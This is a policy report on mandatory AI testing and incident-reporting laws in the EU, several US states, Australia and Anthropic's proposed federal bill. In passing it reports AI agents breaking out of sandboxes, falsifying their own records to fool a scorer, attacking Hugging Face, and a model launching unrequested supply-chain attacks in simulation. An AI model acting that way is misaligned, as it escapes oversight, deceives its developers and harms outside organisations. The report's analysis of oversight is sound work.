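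The problem of foreign models also has little bearing on accidents inside American laboratories. A domestic rule on how companies contain their models during tests would apply to OpenAI and Anthropic regardless of what developers in China publish.

### The new Congress

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027 and will choose the committee chairs, who decide which bills get hearings and can demand documents and testimony from officials and companies. Maggie Hassan, who requested the Government Accountability Office's tests, is likely to lead the Senate committee on homeland security. After the report came out, she said an AI-assisted attack was "a question of when — not if" unless Congress acted.

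The new majority could set a larger budget for CAISSI and ask why it stopped publishing its assessments. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, said she would have supported Obernolte's amendment for $100 million. If H.R. 9363 does not pass before the current Congress ends, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Democratic representative Lori Trahan has criticised the Super Intelligence Force for lacking a durable strategy authorised by Congress. A statute would be harder for a later president to undo than an executive order.

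Trump will still be president and could veto any bill, from a modest increase in CAISI's powers to Anthropic's draft, which would let the government block a release. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. He will also still run the agencies that would have to carry out any new law.

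## Laws that require assessment in the European Union and American states

The European Union has a law that requires companies to test frontier models, but Congress has not passed one. California, New York and Illinois require developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks. The four laws impose different duties, so "mandatory AI testing" does not accurately describe them all.

A duty to test requires the developer of Heron, the imaginary frontier model, to examine it, whatever the results. A duty to publish requires the developer to disclose how it examined Heron and what it found. A duty to obtain permission prevents the developer from releasing Heron until an authority agrees. None of the four laws requires permission. The EU law requires testing and has developers report the results mainly to the EU's regulator. The three state laws mostly require publication, and they require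 testing only indirectly, by holding large developers to the safety plans they publish.

OpenAI's launch of GPT-6 Astra illustrates the difference between a duty to publish and a requirement to get permission before release. On launch day, OpenAI published AISI's finding that Astra had carried out supply-chain attacks in a simulation without being asked to. A duty to publish requires no more than that. If OpenAI had needed permission, an authority could have told it to fix the behaviour before release.

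### Which models the European rules cover

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, places its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on those "with systemic risk", meaning models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*, the Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if it was trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication). The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate other models based on criteria such as their measured capabilities, their number of users and the tools they can use. The Commission applies the rules to any company that places a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based.

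The computing threshold becomes less selective as training gets cheaper. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's detailed safety rules assumed the rules would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. In a July 2025 statement, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years. They asked the Commission to update the threshold and to consider measuring capabilities as well. If the Commission does neither, its staff will have to divide their attention among many models that are far from the frontier.

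### What developers have to do

RGPD's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* gives the text of Article 55 of the EU AI Act, which contains the main duties. Developers must evaluate their models by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, the Act's term for red-teaming. They must assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that arise during development. They must also track serious incidents, report them without undue delay, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity. Article 55 covers both safety and security, unlike OpenAI's call for regulation in April 2023.

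Article 55 is short, and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) fills in the details. Signing is voluntary, and most of the relevant companies have signed, though Meta refused in July 2025. Companies that don't sign must still comply with Article 55 and show in some other way that they do. According to the Code, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the law.

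Every signatory has to examine four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks, and the manipulation of large populations or powerful people. Trump's June order covers only cyberattacks.

If Heron's developer signs the Code, it first writes a framework for judging risk. It has to finish the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about Heron, and at least two weeks before release. The framework must divide risks into measurable tiers, at least one of which Heron has not yet reached. During training, the developer runs light, often automated tests at points chosen in advance.

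The developer carries out the full assessment before release. It works out how Heron could contribute to each kind of harm, tests Heron, estimates the risk and decides whether the risk is acceptable. To prevent weak testing, the Code requires testers to draw out at least as much of Heron's ability as a real attacker could. It also requires a safety margin in case they draw out less.

The developer must protect Heron's weights until it publishes or deletes them. The Code exempts a model from this requirement if someone has already published the weights of a more capable one, which makes sense because a thief could download the better model instead.

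### When outsiders have to test the model

Under the Code, independent evaluators should test a model before release, in addition to the developer's own staff. They should get enough computing power, time and access to the model. This access may include its internal activations, its chain of thought and a helpful-only version. The developer may not store or analyse the evaluators' inputs or the model's answers without the evaluators' permission, because it could otherwise train its next model on the test questions.

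One of the two exceptions is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than another model that counts as safe. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, gives the example of Anthropic training its Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models together. If Anthropic shows that Opus, the most capable, is safe and applies similar safeguards to the other two, it has little left to do for them.

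That is a reasonable way to save effort, but the Code also allows comparison with a model that was on the market before July 2025, when the Code was published. That older model may never have gone through the assessment the Code describes. The developer only needs to know it well and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. This exception should matter little for the most advanced models, because a new model that scores higher than the older one on the relevant tests does not normally qualify.

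The second exception lets a developer go ahead without outside evaluators if it searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and failed to appoint anyone qualified. This exception could matter more than the first, because few organisations can test a frontier model for these dangers and the best known already work for several laboratories at once. A developer that uses it must allow for the extra uncertainty when judging the risk. It must also justify its decision to the Commission, which could object if a qualified evaluator had been available.

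Outside testing continues after release. The developer must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model on the market, and to a version with the fewest safeguards. It may not retaliate against them for what they publish if they follow certain rules, and it normally cannot delay publication for more than 30 business days. METR and Apollo had to negotiate terms like these with the companies.

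### Nobody has to approve a release

Under the Code, the developer decides whether Heron's risks are acceptable, using criteria it wrote, and promises to release the model only if they are. It then explains its reasons in a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The report includes the test results, any available reports from outside evaluators, and at least five random samples of what the model did in each relevant evaluation.

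The AI Office doesn't have to answer. It is entitled to the report by the day of release, but if the Office believes the developer is acting in good faith, the full version can arrive up to 15 business days later. The developer must still provide an interim report explaining why it is going ahead. Customers could therefore be using Heron for three weeks before the Office had all the test results.

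The AI Act does require checks before sale for some other products, called high-risk systems, such as AI in certain medical devices. In July 2026 an amendment postponed those duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties for general-purpose models are separate and have applied since August 2025.

### What the Commission can do since August 2026

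The European Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, a year after they took effect and about three weeks after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. According to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it can now demand information and access to a model for its own evaluations, and impose fines. It can also require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

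The Commission can act against a dangerous model only after it has found a reason to, and even a recall cannot bring back published weights. It prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues", private talks in which its staff ask developers to improve their methods, and to use its formal powers if the talks aren't sufficient.

AISI cannot demand access to models. When Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 from everyone outside the United States, AISI could only wait. If Anthropic had put the model on the European market, the Commission could have required access and fined the company for refusing.

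But the Commission has fewer of the experts who made AISI's testing productive, and it would need them to examine a frontier model's weights. The leaders of the drafting group praised the AI Office's employees but wrote that there were too few of them. They wanted the unit responsible for AI safety to grow to 100 people, and recommended copying AISI's recruitment methods, including trips to California and much higher pay than governments usually offer.

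The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a firm with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. Below a turnover of €500 million, the maximum is €15 million, so a firm with a turnover of €100 million could be fined 15% of its turnover.

The Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks the Act's rules, gives the Commission incomplete or misleading information, ignores a measure it requested, or refuses it access to a model. The fine must be proportionate to the seriousness and length of the offence, so few companies are likely to face the maximum.

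Whether such fines would deter a company depends on how often the Commission catches offenders and how much it fines them. Suppose the firm with €20 billion in turnover expects to earn an extra €100 million by cutting its assessment short and releasing early. If the Commission catches one such case in four and imposes the full €600 million, the expected penalty is €150 million, and the firm does better to finish the assessment. If the Commission typically imposes a tenth of the maximum, the expected penalty falls to €15 million, and the firm gains by cheating. The firm may worry more about the Commission's power to withdraw a model, because it would then lose the income from the release as well.

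### California, New York and Illinois

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations* notes that SB 53 omits the outside audits and the "kill switch" for certain AI that initial proposals would have required. According to the California Legislature's analysis, lawmakers also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and let companies withhold assessments of internal models from the public.

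New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and Illinois with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. The Illinois bill passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July 2026.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Main companies covered** | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with annual revenue above $500 million | Much the same | The same |
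| **What they publish** | A safety framework and a report on each new model | Much the same | The same, plus a summary and redacted copy of the audit |
| **Outside audit** | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |
| **Usual deadline for reporting a critical incident** | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| **In force** | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit duties start a year later |
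| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The New York date comes from Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Illinois penalties are in Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

The states set their computing threshold ten times higher than the EU does. If Heron's developer had used 3 × 10^25 operations, Heron would count as a model with systemic risk under European law, but none of the three states would count it as a frontier model. With 2 × 10^26 operations, it would exceed both thresholds. But if the developer's revenue were only $300 million, California and Illinois would exempt the developer from writing a framework, though it would still have to publish basic facts about Heron and report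 critical incidents.

The penalties are small relative to the revenue of the companies these laws target. A firm with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes, while the largest European fine would cost it 11 days of revenue. If the firm hoped to gain $100 million from a hasty release, a $1 million fine alone would not deter it, even if it were certain to get caught. Fines for several violations could add up, and a state lawsuit would also bring bad publicity.

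### What the states' reports contain

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, modelled largely on the California law, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that describes how they test for dangerous capabilities, decide whether to deploy a model, protect unreleased weights and respond to incidents. The act therefore requires testing indirectly, because a company that has promised to test whether its models can help with biological weapons breaks the law if it doesn't.

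The framework covers only catastrophic risks. Illinois defines these as foreseeable risks that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

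By the day a new model comes out, a large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so. Companies that already publish system cards, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, can include the information there, so the requirement mainly makes their existing practice mandatory. It would be harder for them to stop publishing if a rival stopped or if the results became embarrassing.

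Illinois and California go further than the EU in one respect, by collecting summaries of any assessments large developers make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. Developers must send these summaries to Illinois every three months, or on another schedule they have notified to the state. The summaries are confidential, so only a few officials will see them, but they can cover models a company never intends to sell. The EU's full assessment is due before a model reaches the market, and the research model in the Hugging Face attack was never going to be put on the market.

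### The audit in Illinois

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups California's law, New York's and parts of the EU's together as requiring developers to assess and disclose, and describes independent verification as the new element in Illinois. It is right about audits but understates how much the European Code relies on outsiders. Outsiders test the model under the Code, while in Illinois they check whether the company has done what the law and its own framework require, which they could do without running the model.

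The auditor must have experience with experts in the safety of frontier models. It gets all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer can require the auditor to read these materials on the premises and take no copies. The law does not mention interviews with staff.

The audit report must describe any material departures from the rules and assess the developer's internal controls, and the lead auditor must sign it. The developer must publish a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving it. The developer pays for the audit but may not make payment depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. These rules address the most obvious conflicts of interest, though an auditor may still have an incentive to please the developer in order to be hired again.

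Even a damning audit report would not stop a company from releasing a model. Illinois could seek penalties, and customers and investors could read about the failures. But a company may release several models between yearly audits, so an audit will usually come after a model's release.

Another Illinois provision requires registration, one of two options Altman offered the Senate in 2023; the other was licensing. From January 2027 no large developer may "develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee. The statement gives details such as the company's names, addresses and main owners, and the developer renews it every year. The provision resembles a licence in that the state can stop a company that fails to file, but filing does not depend on whether the model passed a test. New York also required developers to register from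 November 2026, according to WXXI News' *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (2026).

### Which incidents count

All four laws require developers to report certain incidents, but their wording greatly affects which ones the authorities hear about. The attack on Hugging Face is a useful test of that wording because SB 53 was already in force in July 2026 and the other two states use similar rules.

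Illinois law lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Two of them, theft of a model's weights and loss of control over a model, count only if somebody dies or is injured. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. OpenAI's agents injured nobody, and nothing suggests that they caused anything close to $1 billion of damage, so these three categories probably don't apply. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around its controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to produce such behaviour. OpenAI's agents might qualify, since they broke out of their sandboxes and some falsified their own records, but the company could argue that they were mainly trying to fool an automated scorer. A state that wants such attacks reported should require it regardless of whom the agents were trying to deceive.

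The European Code is clearer. A signatory must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days. OpenAI disclosed its part in the July attack within days of discovering it, so a five-day limit would not have sped up disclosure much. The later reports would have been more valuable, because the Code requires a root cause analysis, and the outside investigators could examine the root cause only in part.

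The Code also covers near misses, which it defines as situations in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. Developers do not have to file a separate report for them. But if a near miss suggests that a model's risks are unacceptable, the developer should review its framework, and it may have to update its Model Report and send the updated version to the AI Office. The agents' takeover of an internal OpenAI service in early July might have prompted such a review.

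### A year of SB 53

In November 2026, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study of how California is putting its law, SB 53, into practice. The study describes the law as a way out of a dilemma. Lawmakers who act too early may commit themselves to rules that don't work, and those who wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 therefore lets companies design their own precautions, makes them disclose the evidence, and gives the government ways to check it.

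In the year after Newsom signed the law, models broke into real organisations' systems, and the study predicts that such incidents will become more frequent and more serious. It concludes that California needs stronger arrangements for evaluating models and must ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. It also recommends that the state prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. The call for better incident reports is consistent with the Hugging Face case, which the law's definition may not have covered.

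California has yet to settle which companies SB 53 should cover, how detailed a framework must be, and how officials should sort the incident reports they receive. These choices will determine how well the law works. If officials accept vague frameworks, a company can comply while committing to very little.

SB 53's clearest success so far is that other states have copied it. It is much harder to tell whether the law has made any model safer, because it had been in force for only ten months when the study appeared, and the largest developers were publishing system cards before it existed. Several contributors to the study have since taken jobs at organisations with a stake in the subject, including two at Anthropic and OpenAI and one at the California agency that receives the reports. They know the field well, but readers may want to consider these jobs when weighing the study's description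 of SB 53 as a "critical first step".

### Who may call themselves an auditor

In September 2026, OpenAI endorsed two further California bills concerning the people who assess AI systems. One of them, SB 813, would create a process for the state to designate independent organisations that assess AI risks. The version introduced in 2025 would have given developers that obtained a certificate from such an organisation a defence against some lawsuits over harm caused by their models. Such a defence would give companies a reason to seek an assessment voluntarily, but also a reason to look for the most lenient assessor, so the state would need to be willing to withdraw a designation.

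As introduced in 2025, AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and given people a way to report auditors' misconduct. At present almost anyone can offer to audit an AI system, and a developer's customers have no easy way to tell whether an auditor is careful.

The main gap in SB 53 is that it does not require developers to hire an auditor, and neither bill fills that gap. The bills would be more useful alongside a rule like the one in Illinois, which requires competent auditors but leaves the developer to find them.

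### Australia's proposal

*AI Evaluations Go Mandatory as Models Game Tests* (Mills, 2026) reports that proposed AI Standards legislation in Australia would require frontier companies operating there to allow independent evaluation of their models and to notify the government quickly of incidents. The bill had not passed by 11 November 2026 and could still change.

The proposal followed an incident in which an OpenAI agent accessed government files linked to an old data portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Australian officials have cited the incident as evidence that voluntary arrangements are not enough. A duty to allow evaluation would give Australian testers a right that AISI doesn't have. The duty would cover only testing, since Mills mentions no requirement to get approval before release.

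### Conflicting rules and a federal floor

Companies and their lawyers object that each new law adds to a complicated set of requirements. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an "emerging patchwork" of state AI laws. A frontier developer sells the same model across the country, so it has to follow every state's AI law. Dealing with lawyers, audits and reports takes time that its safety staff could spend on the model, and the burden is heavier for a smaller company.

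The three states' laws differ, but so far they conflict little. A developer that reports every incident within 72 hours also meets California's 15-day limit, and one framework can probably satisfy all three states. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as harmonised enough to amount to a national standard in practice. The objection would become much stronger if ten states each required a yearly audit against slightly different rules, because one audit might not satisfy them all. It would be stronger still if one state required a company to publish information that another prohibited it from disclosing. Illinois reduces that risk by allowing redactions needed to comply with federal or state law.

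Some supporters of state laws reply that Congress should set a federal floor, a national minimum that states can exceed. The companies generally prefer a ceiling, which would replace the states' rules. OpenAI's June plan included a ceiling, and Anthropic's draft federal law also deals with overriding state rules. A floor protects people in states that have passed no laws of their own, but it does not make the rules uniform, because states can still add to it.

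In a sensible compromise, Illinois lets its emergency management agency designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as equivalent to the state's rules. A developer that follows the federal version then counts as complying with the Illinois one. The federal version must be at least as strict on incident reporting and require independent audits. OpenAI's June plan includes both and might qualify if Congress passed it. Trump's executive order would not qualify, because it doesn't require audits. The White House Accord includes a promise of audits, but it has no legal force and does not cover incident reporting.

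No American statute could settle a conflict with Europe. OpenAI and Anthropic were free to go along with the White House's reported request to make AISI wait for new models because their agreements with AISI were voluntary. If the White House asked them to make the European Commission wait after the Commission had formally demanded access, they would have to refuse one of them. The Code lets a developer remove material from its Model Report when national security law requires it, but an informal White House request is not a law, so a company that went along with it could be fined up to 3% of its turnover.

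## Anthropic's proposed law: outside testing with power to block a release

None of the laws in Europe, California, New York or Illinois makes a developer wait for permission to release a frontier model. Anthropic has asked Congress for a law that comes closer to requiring permission. Independent testers would examine the most capable models, and the government could block any that posed too great a danger. Anthropic published a framework in June 2026, its draft bill leaked in October, and Amodei set out five principles on 30 November. The three versions differ considerably on how dangerous a model must be before its release can be blocked.

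### The June framework

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared frontier models to cars, aircraft and medicines, which modern economies need but which can kill many people if companies design them badly. He wanted a regulator modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which must approve an airliner's design before it can carry passengers. A qualified third party would test every model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release.

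Until then, Anthropic had mostly supported transparency laws such as SB 53. Amodei explained that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the worst risks would take or how to test for them, so a strict law might have created paperwork and missed the real dangers. He thought Mythos Preview had since put the risks beyond doubt. OpenAI has moved in the opposite direction since Altman suggested licensing in 2023.

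In its *Advanced AI Framework*, which accompanied the essay, Anthropic (2026) proposed covering developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A developer would be covered only if it also earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Under the spending test, the law could cover the developer of Heron, the imaginary frontier model, even if the developer's revenue was too low for California to require a safety framework.

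Each covered developer would test its models for the four dangers and publish a summary of the results. Every six months it would also publish a risk report that covered any model in internal use that was substantially riskier than the ones on sale. The public report should let a reader reach much the same conclusion about the level of risk as someone with all the developer's information. This standard is demanding because developers often have good reason to withhold the most worrying details.

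Within six months of the law's passage, developers would have to start working regularly with at least one independent evaluator. The evaluator would see the unredacted reports, test the most capable models and question the developer. It would then publish a review saying whether it agreed with the developer's estimate of each risk.

The framework is less strict than the comparison with aircraft suggests, because the evaluator reviews the latest risk report and a developer does not need a certificate for each new model. Heron could therefore reach customers before any outsider had examined it.

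A government agency could intervene if the developer had skipped a required report or evaluation, or if the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest, or had too little time or access. It could also intervene if the developer or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The agency could fine the developer, bar it from deploying further models until it corrected the problem and, in extreme cases, restrict a model already on the market. The provision on time and access is particularly useful. Apollo had three days to test GPT-6 Astra, and an agency with this power could have treated that alone as a violation.

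Anthropic presented these powers as options and suggested ways to limit them. Lawmakers could make the agency go to court for every penalty, or forbid it from acting on its own assessment of a model's risk. The second limit would give the evaluator a great deal of power. If government testers found that Heron could shut down a power grid, but neither the developer nor its evaluator agreed, the agency could act only by showing that the evaluation was flawed.

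### How to stop developers choosing lenient evaluators

Anthropic acknowledged that companies might look for the least demanding evaluator, which it called "evaluator shopping". It suggested that agencies rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their published reasoning and assign highly rated ones to developers at random, especially when the stakes are high.

Suppose Heron is dangerous and two firms are qualified to test it. The strict firm has an 80% chance of finding the danger and the lenient one has a 20% chance. A developer that can choose will hire the lenient firm, so the chance of discovery is 20%. If the agency picks one of the two at random, the chance rises to 50%. If the agency's ratings also exclude the lenient firm, the chance rises to 80%. Random assignment also means that a firm no longer gets more work by being lenient.

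This would work only if the ratings were accurate. An evaluator could publish impressive reasoning about weak tests, so the agency would occasionally need a second evaluator to test the same model. The pool of evaluators is also very small. If only two or three organisations can examine a frontier model, excluding one might leave the others with too much work. Anthropic proposed public or pooled industry funding to help new evaluators get started. It also thought a government agency could eventually do the evaluations itself.

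### The October draft bill

On 16 October, Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress a confidential draft bill. The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers* quoted a company spokesperson who confirmed that the draft existed and said it represented the proposals in the June framework. However, the draft was weaker than the framework in some important respects.

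Under the reported terms, the government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a "foreseeable, imminent" risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The June framework set the threshold at a "significant" risk, which did not have to be imminent. It also listed a fourth danger, automated research, which is not among the reported grounds for blocking a model.

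Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine each laboratory and its models. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the laboratories could pay the evaluators, provided payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have to tell the department within 72 hours of completing its assessment. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* adds that developers would also have to write safety frameworks, publish a report on each new model, protect whistleblowers and report critical incidents.

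No other federal department or official could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use. Anthropic has an obvious interest in such a rule. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that export controls cut off access to two of its models on 12 June and that Anthropic restored access only on 1 July. No judge had to approve that suspension. However, the Commerce Department imposed those controls, and the reported wording does not make clear whether it could do so again.

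Safety advocates objected that the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Four days after the leak, Anthropic said it would revise the bill. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, said on X that the draft was "pretty reasonable" and went further than other frontier laboratories had, but he considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act. That bill, which Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced in the House over the summer, would also let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models.

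### Heron under the draft bill

Heron's developer first tests the model under its own safety framework and decides whether the results are good enough. It also chooses and pays the evaluator. The reported bill requires periodic evaluations but does not require one before each release. If the last evaluation was in March and Heron is ready in May, the developer may be able to release it before the next evaluation.

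Suppose the evaluator does examine Heron before launch and finds that it can break into the control systems of water companies. The evaluator has to alert the government only if it decides that the risk is both imminent and of the required size. Even then, the 72 hours start only when the assessment is complete. An evaluator that found the problem in the first week of a two-month assessment could wait until the end to report it. If the assessment ended on a Monday and Heron launched that Wednesday, the evaluator could report on Thursday, a day after the launch.

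The Commerce Department then decides whether to go to court. It would probably ask its own testing centre for advice, but the centre has only about 30 staff and may not have seen Heron. The reports include no deadline for the department's decision. The department also answers to the president, so an administration that opposed regulation could ignore a convincing warning. No other agency could suspend the model, so the warning might lead to no action.

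If the department goes to court, the judge decides, subject to appeal. The developer would have the model, most of the evidence and well-paid experts. Federal judges can issue temporary orders within days in urgent cases. In its June framework, Anthropic suggested fast-tracking these lawsuits and allowing temporary blocks that would lapse unless a court upheld them. The reported terms would not require Heron's developer to wait while the department and the judge considered the case. If it published the weights during that time, an order to suspend Heron would come too late.

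A court would require evidence and explain its decision, which is a protection Anthropic lacked in June. But the bill needs a short mandatory wait before release, because otherwise the developer could launch before the court decides.

### Whether anyone could show an imminent risk before release

A test before release can show that a risk is foreseeable. Mythos Preview carried out complete attacks on a simulated network, which made it quite easy to foresee attacks on weakly defended real ones. Showing that such an attack is imminent is much harder, because that depends on who will get the model, what they want to do and whether the safeguards will stop them.

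Suppose testers estimate a 5% chance that, within a year of Heron going on sale, someone will use it in an attack that causes $2 billion of damage. The expected damage is $100 million, which could easily justify delaying the release by a few weeks. But few people would call a 5% chance spread over a year "imminent". The word fits a biological attack even less well, because the attacker would need time to make the weapon after getting the model's help.

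The government could argue that a dangerous model poses an imminent risk when it is about to be released. A judge might accept this, especially if the developer was about to publish the weights. Loss of control may be easier to prove, because agents can break out of their tests long before release. But the attack on Hugging Face injured nobody and apparently caused far less than $1 billion of damage. The government would have had to persuade a judge that a far worse attack was about to happen. Even Amodei's September warning about the damage agents could do within a year might not have met the standard in Anthropic's bill.

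Critics quoted in Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) complained that the thresholds let technology companies dictate acceptable body counts. California and Illinois already use the same numbers, but to define the risks that a developer must plan for and report on, whereas the draft bill uses them to decide when the government may intervene. A threshold that is sensible for requiring a report can be much too high for stopping a release. Still, removing the word "imminent" would probably strengthen the bill more than lowering the casualty threshold from 50 to 20.

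### Five principles in November

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei called his five principles "an early outline" of possible legislation. They would give the government more power than the draft bill would.

Amodei's first principle is that companies should assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using one internally, and should publicly disclose serious incidents. This would have covered OpenAI's research model in the Hugging Face attack. His second principle is mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license. The government could block internal training and use as well as commercial releases if they presented "an unacceptable risk to the public". Amodei wanted a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.

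*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) supported the power to block a release. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, doubted that any process could avoid contested judgements, because the science of assessing these risks is so immature. Lifland still preferred a power to block releases to trusting companies to judge the dangers of their own products.

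The third principle would require every frontier company to admit embedded evaluators and give them nearly the same access as an employee. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version could not have prevented the Hugging Face attack. Apollo stands to benefit from the requirement because it hopes to do such work, but the record of the July attack supports its argument.

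The fourth principle would limit the speed of recursive self-improvement. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve the abilities of later ones, and an agency could lengthen the wait. If Heron finished training on 1 March, its developer could not use it to design a better Heron until 30 April at the earliest. In the meantime, the company's researchers could study Heron, and older models could keep helping with research.

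In Lifland's forecasting model, a wait of this length would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. These are median estimates with wide uncertainty. They also generously assume that the rule applies to every small improvement from January 2027. A rule limited to "significantly greater capabilities" might delay progress less, because a company could make many improvements that each fell just below the threshold.

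Under the fifth principle, the government could block the training or deployment of models that reached certain capabilities unless safety and security had improved to match. Lifland would rather cap the computing power that companies can use for AI research. A cap would be easier to check, because inspectors can count chips more reliably than they can judge whether a safeguard is sufficient. But it would restrict harmless research, which a rule based on a model's dangers could allow.

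### What Anthropic already does

Since October, Anthropic has given six METR employees laptops, office space and access to internal tools broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish its conclusions without prior approval, and Anthropic may request redactions only in narrow categories such as customer data and details of a model's architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that METR may say publicly what kind of material it removed and whether it agrees with the removal.

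Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. Only METR has the deepest access. Evaluators in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, including SecureBio, need the company's permission to publish. The June framework would have left evaluators generally free to publish, but its minimum was one evaluator, which METR alone would satisfy.

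In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objected that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Anthropic had compared the arrangement to bank supervision, but Krell pointed out that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners. Six people with an employee's access also have to read an employee's volume of documents, and anything they don't get to goes unreviewed. Krell still preferred the arrangement to nothing and wanted the team to grow as the models become more capable.

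Anthropic has started to assess risks when it trains models and uses them internally. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), dozens of Anthropic's technical staff have moved to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and more than 100 others are to follow. Anthropic has also delayed pretraining its next model. The National quoted Amodei as saying that no safety incident had caused the delay, and that the company would extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

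Anthropic is trying a voluntary version of the speed limit, a 14-day wait before a new frontier model can help make later ones more capable. Amodei's proposal would have Congress impose a minimum of 60 days. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept to it while AI increasingly automated AI research, would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks. He thinks the six-week delay to pretraining sets back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime, though he considers that figure slightly too low.

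Anthropic has a reasonable excuse for the shorter wait, since a company that was alone in waiting 90 days would fall behind its rivals. But Anthropic also decides what the rule covers. Safety and security research is exempt, and some of that work, such as building a better tool for finding errors in a training run, can make the next model both safer and more capable.

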